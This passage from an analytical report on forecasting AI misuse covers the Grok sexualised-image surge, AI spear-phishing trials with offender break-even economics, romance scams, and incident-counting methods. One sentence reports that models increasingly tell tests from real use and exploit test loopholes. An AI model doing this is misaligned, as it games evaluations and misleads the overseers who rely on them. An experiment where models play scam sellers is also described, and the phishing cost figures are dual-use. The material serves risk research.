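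| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53%, with no overall total |

All three used AI models to classify the pictures, with some human checking. The gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million arises mostly because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. CCDH's total has little sampling error. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which gives a margin of error below one percentage point. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

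None of these studies could establish who had consented, though Bouchaud's finding about replies suggests that most people in the pictures hadn't asked for them. Early estimates were far too low. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a company that saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the part of the output it monitored, while the New York Times figures work out at almost 140 a minute over the nine days.

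X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. Users could therefore still misuse Grok if they paid.

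About a week later, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing, and that Grok would block such images wherever they were illegal (*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*). AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in under 10% of images by 13–14 January, down from about half. But on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

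The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. On X, people kept asking Grok to change women's appearance after it had apparently stopped complying. ISD counted more than 33,000 of these requests in February and 15,000 in March. Both counts were well below the January peak, which suggests that much of the demand depended on Grok complying.

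Governments reacted within days. Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, was already describing criticism from several countries on 6 January. AI Forensics' timeline gives the main steps:

- **2 January:** French authorities opened an investigation.
- **8 January:** The European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok.
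- **12 January:** Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began an investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Some countries lifted their bans on Grok after xAI added safeguards, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

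The investigations moved much more slowly. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes, and in October it was still publishing updates on the Grok case. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce its existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce such risks, although AI Forensics points out that the act did not cover Grok's own website and apps.

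The episode is a clearer test of the capability claim for volume than for concern. Output rose 14-fold when access became easier, with no sign that the pictures had become more realistic. ISD found that news coverage of AI-made intimate images also rose, from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January, but Musk's fame, his bikini picture and the public display of the images could all have attracted reporters. The nudification sites, which produced their images in private, had tens of millions of visitors in the same months but received much less attention. Visibility may therefore explain as much of the concern as accessibility does.

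### When access and realism improve together

One objection to scoring accessibility separately is that it usually improves along with realism. In August 2024, for example, a developer released an open-weight image generator that made better pictures and was cheaper to customise. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of models imitating real people jumped that month. Their data can't show whether uploaders wanted the better pictures or the cheaper customisation, so attributing the jump to either one would be a guess.

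Researchers can separate the effects of capability and accessibility only when one changes and the other stays roughly the same. This happened with Grok in the first week of January and again in the second, when a payment requirement and then refusals reduced access to a tool that could still make the same pictures. The removal of nudification apps from app-store searches in 2026 may allow another comparison. If reports from schools fell afterwards in places where pupils had relied on those apps, that would be evidence that access had been driving the harm.

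Access to AI video has lagged behind its realism. *From Celebrities to Anyone* gives an example in which a generated clip costs about 17 times as much as an image, and making clips at home takes a more powerful computer than many users own. Even so, videos made up 34% of the fakes in that study. Video probably scores lowest on cost, including equipment, so a fall in that cost would be a more useful warning than another improvement in picture quality.

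Even a high score on every obstacle does not guarantee misuse. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and political consultants. Tools that could produce convincing content were widely available, but deceptive fakes of candidates were less common than the fact-checkers and journalists had expected. Indian consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

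Fear of consequences is thus another obstacle, and better tools do not remove it. It restrains an anonymous user far less than a consultant who could lose clients. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers did so in public replies, which suggests that few expected to be punished. A forecaster who applies the image scores to political fakes without accounting for this fear will predict too many fakes.

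## Measuring effect on targets and profit to attackers

A convincing fake that is easy to make can still earn the offender nothing. Someone who impersonated a Ferrari executive on a call failed because the recipient checked the caller's identity by asking about something the real executive would know. In Japan in 2026, a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, cite both cases to argue that researchers should test whole encounters as well as clips. They propose measuring an *attack prevention rate*, the share of attacks that fail before the target does what the attacker wants.

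A phishing email has to reach the inbox, persuade the recipient to act, and give the attacker something he can turn into money. Most human trials measure only the second step, using the *click rate*, the share of recipients who click a link. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click alone often doesn't compromise someone, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The share of people who lose money is therefore usually much smaller than the click rate.

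### The 2024 trial

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited through universities. The participants had stated their university and field of work and were expecting targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Email | Click rate | Human time per email, as estimated |
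|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Fully automated | 54% | 1 minute |
| AI with human help | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

AI researched each target and wrote the automated emails. Several studies from the previous year had found that AI needed human help to match experts, so this result seemed to show that AI had crossed a capability threshold.

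But with about 25 people in each group, the trial is too small to establish that AI and experts are equally persuasive. The confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%, and the true difference between the two methods could be up to 28 percentage points in either direction.

A formatting fault may also have raised the experts' 54% click rate. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports that the fault changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and that 72% of the people who received those emails clicked. Only five of the other 13 expert emails, or 38%, got a click. All the study's click rates may be too low, however, because 41 of the 101 participants neither clicked nor claimed their $5 reward within a week, and some of them may never have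 seen the email.

A university had already seen a click rate close to 54% before such AI tools existed. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) found that 55% of 1,350 students clicked on phishing emails. The rate ranged from 42% to 78% depending on the message, so changing the story made a difference of 36 points with no change in technology. A forecaster shouldn't read a high click rate as a sign of AI's progress unless the same trial also includes human-written emails.

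### A field trial with 7,741 people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from the largest test of tailored emails, which was part of the security training at a German university. The researchers found public information about roughly half of the university's 7,741 employees. AI wrote individual emails to 3,310 of these people, and a senior security researcher wrote to another 100, spending seven minutes on each email. Most of the remaining employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

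The researcher's tailored emails had a click rate of 24.2%, compared with 10.0% for the AI's. The two generic emails did about equally well, at 4.1% for the human-written one and 3.7% for the AI-written one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with about 9,000 university employees, also found that AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. The evidence that AI matches people is therefore stronger for a single message sent to everyone than for messages tailored to each recipient.

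The difference between the 24.2% and 10.0% click rates is too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold for the best AI models. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better target profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers. The human result also depends on one skilled writer. Employees knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

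The paper reports that AI tailoring almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. This probably overstates the effect, because most recipients of generic emails had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had public information online, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about 70%.

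More information about a target didn't make the AI's emails more effective. Among people with the most public information, 6.3% clicked, compared with about 12% of the others. The researchers found that longer profiles led the AI to paraphrase more and drift from the known facts.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, found a similar problem when details were wrong. They asked 180 US workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that used increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The share of answers in which people said they would open the link rose from 32% for emails based only on their workplace to 43% for emails that also drew on information about a colleague and a shared project. But incorrect or vague details made people suspicious. One participant, who didn't write lesson plans, rejected an email about them.

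The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so the 43% figure does not predict how many people would click at work. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. When participants did not choose the link, the share of their answers that were to report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased. If employees behave the same way at work, a security team will get fewer warnings about tailored attacks.

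Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, likewise found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails based on social media posts than of real phishing emails. They did not measure clicks. Before such AI tools, tailoring emails took a lot of work, but it could already be very effective. In an experiment from that time, which the paper cites, information about a target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

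### Scams that depend on conversation

Many frauds take weeks of conversation before the victim pays. In *romance-baiting*, scammers build a friendship or romance online and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) compared AI with human operators in the trust-building stage. Volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app.

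Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46%) installed the app at the AI's request and about four (18%) at the human operator's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, which one described as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

The comparison probably favoured the AI. It was compared with people from a university who had six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may simply have preferred one of the apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study does show that an AI can pass as a person for a week and get people to do what it asks.

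Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from the scam business in Southeast Asia, mostly low-level workers, many of whom had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the scripted messaging that comes before the request for money. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages, and none described a scam that ran without people.

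The main reason they gave was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI access. Managers also left the final request for money to senior staff, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. So AI may have become persuasive enough for most of this work before it became cheap enough to replace the people doing it.

### The attacker's profit

A simple formula brings persuasion and cost together:

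expected profit per target = success rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost

The success rate here is the click rate. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a payment, and the payoff is the average amount the offender then receives. Setting the profit to zero gives the *break-even success rate*, the share of attempts that must succeed for the attacker to cover costs:

break-even success rate = cost ÷ (conversion rate × payoff)

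In their 2024 paper, Heiding and colleagues use a medium conversion rate of 2.35% and a payoff of $136, so an average click is worth $3.20. They value the offender's time at what he could earn in an ordinary job. In their low-wage case, this is $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia. An expert's half hour then costs $2.74, and sending the email costs another cent. The automated version takes a minute of human time, worth 9 cents, plus 5 cents for computing and sending:

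expert: $2.75 ÷ $3.20 ≈ 86%

automated: $0.14 ÷ $3.20 ≈ 4.4%

The expert and the automated version both had a success rate of 54%. The expert loses about $1.01 per target compared with an ordinary job, while the automated version makes $1.58. If the two are equally persuasive, the whole difference in profit comes from cost, and the threshold AI crossed was one of cost.

Human help no longer pays for itself either. It raised the click rate by about two percentage points over full automation, but for each target this was worth only 7 cents and added 31 cents in labour.

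An offender must first build the automated system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this would take 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120:

$16,120 ÷ $1.58 ≈ 10,200 targets

At that scale, about 5,500 people would click and 129 would pay. A gang with a list of 100,000 addresses has reason to build such a system, but one that attacks a few dozen people has little.

The cost of an attack matters much less when a single victim can lose a lot of money. If the payoff is $243,000, the amount lost in the 2019 voice-cloning fraud, and the conversion rate stays the same, an expert would break even with a success rate of about 0.05%. Criminals could already afford to spend half an hour tailoring a message to a finance manager, and automation makes it worth doing the same for people who would lose only $136.

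### Whether the cost result survives the field data

The 2024 calculation combines the success rate of one kind of email with the cost of another. The experts wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in their group, yet the calculation counts half an hour of work for each recipient. If that half hour covered all 25 people, the cost would be 11 cents per person, and the break-even rate would fall from 86% to 3.7%, slightly below that of the automated version. Half an hour is a fair estimate for an email written for one person, since the researchers needed about 34 minutes per target when they did the AI's work by hand. But they did not test how often such emails succeed.

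The German trial avoids this problem because Czybik and colleagues measured both the time and the success of individually written emails. The table below combines their results with the 2024 wage, conversion rate, payoff and sending cost. The generic row uses the 6% click rate among people with public information and ignores the time needed to write the one message sent to everyone.

| Email in the German trial | Click rate | Cost per target | Break-even rate | Profit per target |
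|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a researcher | 24% | $0.65 | 20% | $0.13 |
| Tailored by AI | 10% | $0.04 | 1.3% | $0.28 |
| Generic | 6% | $0.01 | 0.3% | $0.18 |

The AI was less than half as persuasive as the researcher but made about twice as much per target. It could also write to thousands of people, while the researcher spent nearly 12 hours on 100. These results support the claim about cost but contradict the claim about equal persuasion. A forecaster who waited for AI to match the best human writers would have missed this threshold.

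The advantage over generic phishing is much smaller, at 10 cents per target. Most of it would disappear if each AI email also needed a minute of human attention, as in the 2024 calculation. AI therefore made tailored phishing of ordinary people newly worthwhile, whereas mass phishing was already profitable. Based on the field results, an offender would need about 58,000 targets to recover the $16,120 development cost, nearly six times as many as in the 2024 estimate. Anyone who could copy or buy a finished system would need far fewer.

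### Borrowed numbers

The conversion rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody had a reliable figure for phishing, so Heiding and colleagues based theirs on legitimate online marketing, where rates range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. They took the payoff from an industry estimate. In the 2026 version, they replaced the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25 an hour. Each row below changes one assumption in the original calculation.

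| Assumption changed | Break-even rate, expert | Break-even rate, automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 4.4% |
| Conversion rate of 0.6% | Over 100% | 17% |
| Conversion rate of 7.9% | 26% | 1.3% |
| Global average wage, $2.25 an hour | 36% | 2.7% |
| US average wage, $34.55 an hour | Over 100% | 20% |

With a 54% click rate, the automated version makes money in every row, while the expert does so in only two. At the global average wage, tailored phishing by experts was already slightly profitable, and automation made it much more so. An attacker at that wage needs 9,878 targets to recover the development cost. This number is far more sensitive to the conversion rate, and in the 2024 version it ranges from 2,859 at the highest rate to 54,123 at the lowest.

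Even the lowest conversion rate from marketing could be too high for crime, because banks can stop payments and victims can change their passwords. At a 54% click rate, the automated version would break even if about one click in 500 led to a payment, while the expert would need one in 27. The general conclusion could therefore hold even if the conversion rate is far off, but the estimates of profit per target would be wrong.

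### The work after the click

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the offender's work between the click and the payment. For a scam that depends on correspondence, this work may be most of the cost. Herley's argument about Nigerian scammers implied that cheap conversation would help them more than better prose, and a recent experiment estimated the cost of such conversation.

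Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten AI models play the seller in a common scam, in which the victim pays a delivery fee for a free item that never arrives. Other copies of the same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. The conversations cost at most $18 in total, or about 1.5 cents each. At that rate, a single payment of only $35 would cover the cost of about 2,300 conversations.

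The 61% does not estimate how many real people would pay, because every simulated buyer wanted the item and was willing to pay for delivery, and three of the four types needed little reassurance. The fourth type wanted evidence of who the seller was and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model complied. The costs also leave out accounts, advertisements and payment processing. The experiment is better evidence of what AI models will do and how much it costs to use them this way.

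The models varied widely in their willingness to comply. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Kimi obtained payment in 99. An offender needs only one cheap model that complies. The low price also suggests that the cost barrier described by romance-baiting insiders may be falling, although weeks of chat use far more computing than a short sale.

### Filters and adapting targets

Spam filters can change the result more than any of the wage assumptions. If a filter blocked 97% of the automated emails in the 2024 trial, the success rate per email sent would fall from 54% to 1.6%, below the 4.4% break-even rate. The attack would become unprofitable once the filter blocked about 92% of the emails.

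Filters vary widely in how many AI-written phishing emails they catch. Heiding and colleagues had AI models screen 363 phishing emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of them. It caught all the AI-written emails from their trial, while GPT-4o caught only 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included just 18 legitimate emails, too few to show that a company could safely block everything it flagged. In the German trial, the university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. The researchers had set the system to let their emails through during the trial, so the click rates don't account for filtering.

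Offenders can also change their emails until a filter lets them through, and targets can learn. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. At the German university, click rates fell from 5.3% and 7.0% in earlier exercises in 2024 to 4.1% for the similar human-written email in the trial. Czybik and colleagues think employees may have become more careful, though holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

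Cheap attacks can stay profitable despite a lot of adaptation. With the costs and payoffs used here, the researcher's tailored emails would lose money if their click rate fell from 24% to below 20%. The AI's emails would stay profitable until their click rate fell from 10% to about 1.3%.

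## Finding the onset of harm in incident data

Profit estimates indicate when a misuse has become worth an offender's time. To find out when it began to harm more people, a forecaster needs records of real cases, and a count of those depends on three things:

reported cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of cases reported

*Exposure* is how much people use or encounter the technology. If exposure, the harmfulness of each use and the share of incidents reported each grow by 26%, the incident count doubles. The count alone can't show whether a misuse has become more dangerous, more common or just better reported.

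### Writing the question before counting

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) recommends starting with a *monitoring question* that names the population at risk, what exposes it, the harm to count and the period. For example, among US residents who encounter online investment scams that use deepfake video, images or voices, how many lose money each year?

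The framework then compares the change in harm with the change in exposure between two periods, in this case 2024 and 2025. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by half, from about 48,000 to 73,000, but most of them don't mention AI. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 also suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. That share wouldn't affect the trend if it stayed the same, but a rise to 7.2% would increase complaints by half even if the number of victims didn't change.

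Exposure is even harder to estimate, because nobody records how many deepfake scams people see. The number of American adults online, about 249 million, is easy to find but has barely changed since 2023. Complaints per online adult rose by half over that period. But if scam attempts quadrupled, complaints per attempt fell by more than 60%.

Each question gets one of five labels:

| Label | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
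|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |
| Unclassifiable | Too uncertain | Or too uncertain |

Mengesha and colleagues label the investment scams unclassifiable, but they think exposure probably rose faster than harm, which would make the scams "mitigating". The number of victims can still grow under that label. In another of their examples, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 to 1,021 in a year, but the distance driven roughly tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to fewer than six. Whether a misuse crosses the harm threshold depends on the number of victims, so it can cross even as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

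### Correcting the count

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that health agencies use to correct for late and incomplete case counts. It applies them to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents that volunteers submit, mostly from news articles. To see what the corrections do, suppose the database lists 10 deepfake incidents for January and, so far, 24 for June.

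The first correction is for delay. Recent counts are too low because some incidents have not yet reached the database. The researchers measure how long earlier incidents took to appear, then divide each recent count by the share of incidents expected to have appeared by now. If that share is 80% for June, its count of 24 becomes 30, three times January's figure. In actual data on deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months, so only the last four months need correcting.

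Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated this exposure by adding up the "stars" of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because tools go out of date. If this index doubled between January and June, incidents per unit of exposure rose by only 50%.

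Stars are a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes. They reflect the interests of people who can use shared code and leave out the websites and chatbots that everyone else uses, so a surge like the one on Grok would not change the index.

The third correction is for media attention. When deepfakes are in the news, journalists and volunteers look harder for examples. The researchers estimated this effect from Google searches for "deepfake" and found that a rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 88% more incidents. If searches rose by that much between January and June, the adjusted rate fell by 20%:

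3 ÷ 2 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 0.8

So the adjustment turns a tripling in the count into a fall in the rate. But the 88% is very uncertain. Its standard error is consistent with anything from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the adjusted rate could have risen by 77% or fallen by 64%. The correction can also remove real harm from the estimate, because a shocking case makes people search for the word.

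In practice, one regression handles both exposure and attention. It predicts the number of incidents for each month, and the researchers look at what is left over:

excess = log(incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

The prediction also includes a curve for the general trend over time. If real harm accelerates smoothly, the curve fits some of that acceleration, so the excess over the prediction understates it.

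### Looking for a break

An algorithm called PELT then searches for dates when the average excess changed. It compares different ways of cutting the series into segments and applies a penalty for each cut, so it keeps only the cuts that improve the fit by more than the penalty.

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found two breaks in the adjusted excess. It fell in July 2020, then rose in March 2022 and remained higher on average over the following 43 months. The raw number of incidents stayed near zero until 2023, almost a year after the adjusted excess rose.

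That date depends on the settings.

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis (stars lose half their weight in 24 months) | March 2022 |
| Sensitivity test, 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Sensitivity test, 24 months | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty, giving five segments | January 2023 |

Every version has a change from a low level to a higher one, which the researchers reasonably treat as their main result. The timing of the change is much less certain, since the estimated dates differ by up to 16 months. The 24-month half-life appears twice with different dates, so something else must also affect the date.

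January 2023 is the easiest date to defend. The monthly averages in the paper imply that only about two dozen of the 296 incidents happened before then, too few to locate an earlier break precisely. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But in their list of tools, they attribute a surge in 2023 to Roop, which fits the later date better.

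These dates don't apply to any particular misuse category, because the incidents include deepfakes of all kinds. Someone forecasting voice-clone fraud would need to repeat the analysis with only voice-clone fraud incidents, and might not have enough of them.

The five-segment version also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier segment. Yet the excess was close to its long-run average, because the index of stars had grown so much that incidents per star had fallen.

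A break also gives little indication of what will happen next. Three forecasting models fitted to the same incident counts projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

### Assigning a phase

The last step is to place the misuse in one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic.

| Phase | What the adjusted data look like |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has noticed any |
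| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents without sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents level off at a high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less damage |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and minor because controls work |

The move from rare occurrence to rapid expansion comes closest to a harm crossing. In the deepfake case, however, the series went from a quiet period to an endemic one with no month of rapid expansion. This may be partly because the algorithm detects steps, and so tends to turn a gradual rise into a sudden one.

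Abraham and colleagues want experts to choose the phase, with the model's output as one piece of evidence. They had to overrule that output when classifying deepfakes since March 2022. Their numerical rules gave "endemic, mitigated", but they chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the problem structurally.

A comparison using self-driving car data gave the researchers a stronger reason not to rely on the model alone. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision, so the researchers could check the news-based database against official records. They applied the same phase rules to both, and the phases matched in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database also missed most of the dates at which the official series changed.

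The researchers then read the news reports behind the counts and could tell from them when the company Cruise expanded in California and when it stopped after a serious accident in October 2023. Both events matched important changes in the official series. This is encouraging, but the researchers did the reading themselves. It would be a fairer test to have the reports read by an independent panel that had not seen the official records.

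The other case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. The researchers consider the deepfake signal reliable enough to inform a decision because the change from low to high persisted under different settings. But every setting used the same incidents, drawn from news reports. If journalists began to report a kind of deepfake they had previously ignored, the same false rise would appear under every setting.

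### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

In April 2026 the FBI published its first separate figures for AI-related online crime, including fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of these losses, and "distress" scams, the FBI's term for fake family emergencies, account for just over $5 million.

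One year of data can't show a trend. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* notes that the FBI's annual report had never had a section on AI before. In its table for people over 60, the FBI marks the AI label as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. An analyst who read those entries as zeros would see a jump from zero to 3,143 complaints. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) mainly argues that detection research has neglected the most common harms, but it also describes AI-related complaints to the FBI as growing more than tenfold over several years. The FBI's own tables do not support that claim.

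The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It therefore leaves out victims who never suspected AI, and the FBI believes there are many. But it would include a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading", even if the swindler had used no AI.

The report also makes it hard to isolate a single category of misuse. The breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints. The number of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

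The second year's figure will need just as much care, because publicity about the first may lead more victims to mention AI. Suppose 100,000 victims of AI-assisted fraud complain every year. If the share who mention AI goes from 22% to 33%, the count rises by half with no change in the fraud. The FBI could provide a baseline by having analysts read a random sample of complaints from 2024 and apply the same label. The count could also rise because people file more complaints of all kinds. People over 60 filed 37% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024. If that happened again, AI-related complaints from this group would have to rise by more than 37% to make up a larger share of the group's complaints.

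A new category can also lead people to count the same money twice. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and AI-enabled fraud, "measured for the first time", added another $6.3 billion. Both estimates are about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figures. Since the FBI's AI label applies to complaints already in its total, the $6.3 billion is probably part of the $148.2 billion.

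An agency can change how it records even an old category without warning. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose eightfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024. No other type of crime in the table grew nearly as fast that year, which suggests that the FBI may have changed how it recorded these complaints. A forecaster should rule that out before attributing the increase to AI-written phishing and treating 2024 as the year of a harm crossing.

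### The Internet Watch Foundation's count of abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material online, counted 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Raza cites these figures and describes the increase as 260-fold.

The foundation counts videos that its analysts have assessed, so the number depends on where they look and for how long. If they gained access to a forum where offenders shared AI-made videos, they could find hundreds in a week, including some that had been there for months. One prolific offender could also add hundreds to the count. Because the starting figure is so low, finding just 13 more videos in 2024 would have halved the increase.

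Better searching is still very unlikely to explain the whole rise. Even if it had made the analysts ten times as productive, the remaining increase would be about 26-fold. So 2025 is a reasonable date for a harm crossing in AI-made abuse videos, but 260-fold is not a reliable estimate of how much the problem grew. Annual totals also can't show whether the rise began in January or October.

The foundation could separate the spread of such videos from changes in its search by publishing the number found per 100 hours of searching a fixed set of sites. An organisation that has to change its method can run the old and new searches side by side for a while. If the old search finds 40 cases in a month and the new one finds 100, dividing later counts by 2.5 makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones.

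A change in who supplies the data can distort a trend in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people made 84% of submissions to the AI Incident Database, so harm could appear to fall if a few of them lost interest. They suspect a similar problem in Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, which combine records from many organisations. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

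### When monitoring becomes the news

Organisations that track incidents can also raise public concern. In 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, point out that the "study" was an informal post. They take the episode as a sign that the public strongly wants such judgements and that experts need to make them carefully.

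A forecaster who used the blog post and the article as separate evidence of harm would count the same incidents twice. The article was still evidence of salience, since it brought deepfake fraud to a large audience regardless of what prompted it.

Coverage like this can then enter the incident data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. It may treat articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and it sometimes includes general articles about a trend. Mengesha and colleagues checked its entries on chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

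News articles also repeat old figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported the FBI's count on 7 April, and Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026) used the same numbers on 1 December. A measure of salience should count both articles, but a measure of harm should include the FBI's figure only once, under 2025.

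## Turning evaluation results into a dated forecast

Incident counts show when harm has already begun. To date a crossing in advance, a forecaster has to start from something that changes earlier, such as an AI model's score on a test, and work forward:

evaluation score → success on targets → profit or ease for the attacker → number of attackers → reported harm → salience

Each step in the forecast needs its own estimate. For phishing, field trials have measured how often attacks succeed, and the break-even formula converts that rate into profit. But nobody has a good estimate of how many people would take up phishing if it paid slightly better.

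Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the middle of this chain for nine kinds of cyberattack. They treat the expected harm in a year as a product:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each factor with and without AI. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the total. No single factor was responsible for most of the increase across the nine cases.

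Errors multiply along such a chain. Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors were in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical combined error is a factor of 3^√4, or nine. Murray and colleagues handle this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its plausible range and multiplies the values.

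A ninefold error in the amount of harm can still be a small error in the date if harm is growing quickly. It moves the forecast crossing of the threshold by about 11 months if harm grows tenfold a year, but by more than three years if harm only doubles each year.

The test score at the start of the chain can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A score may therefore understate or overstate what a model can do for an offender.

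### Why misuse can jump

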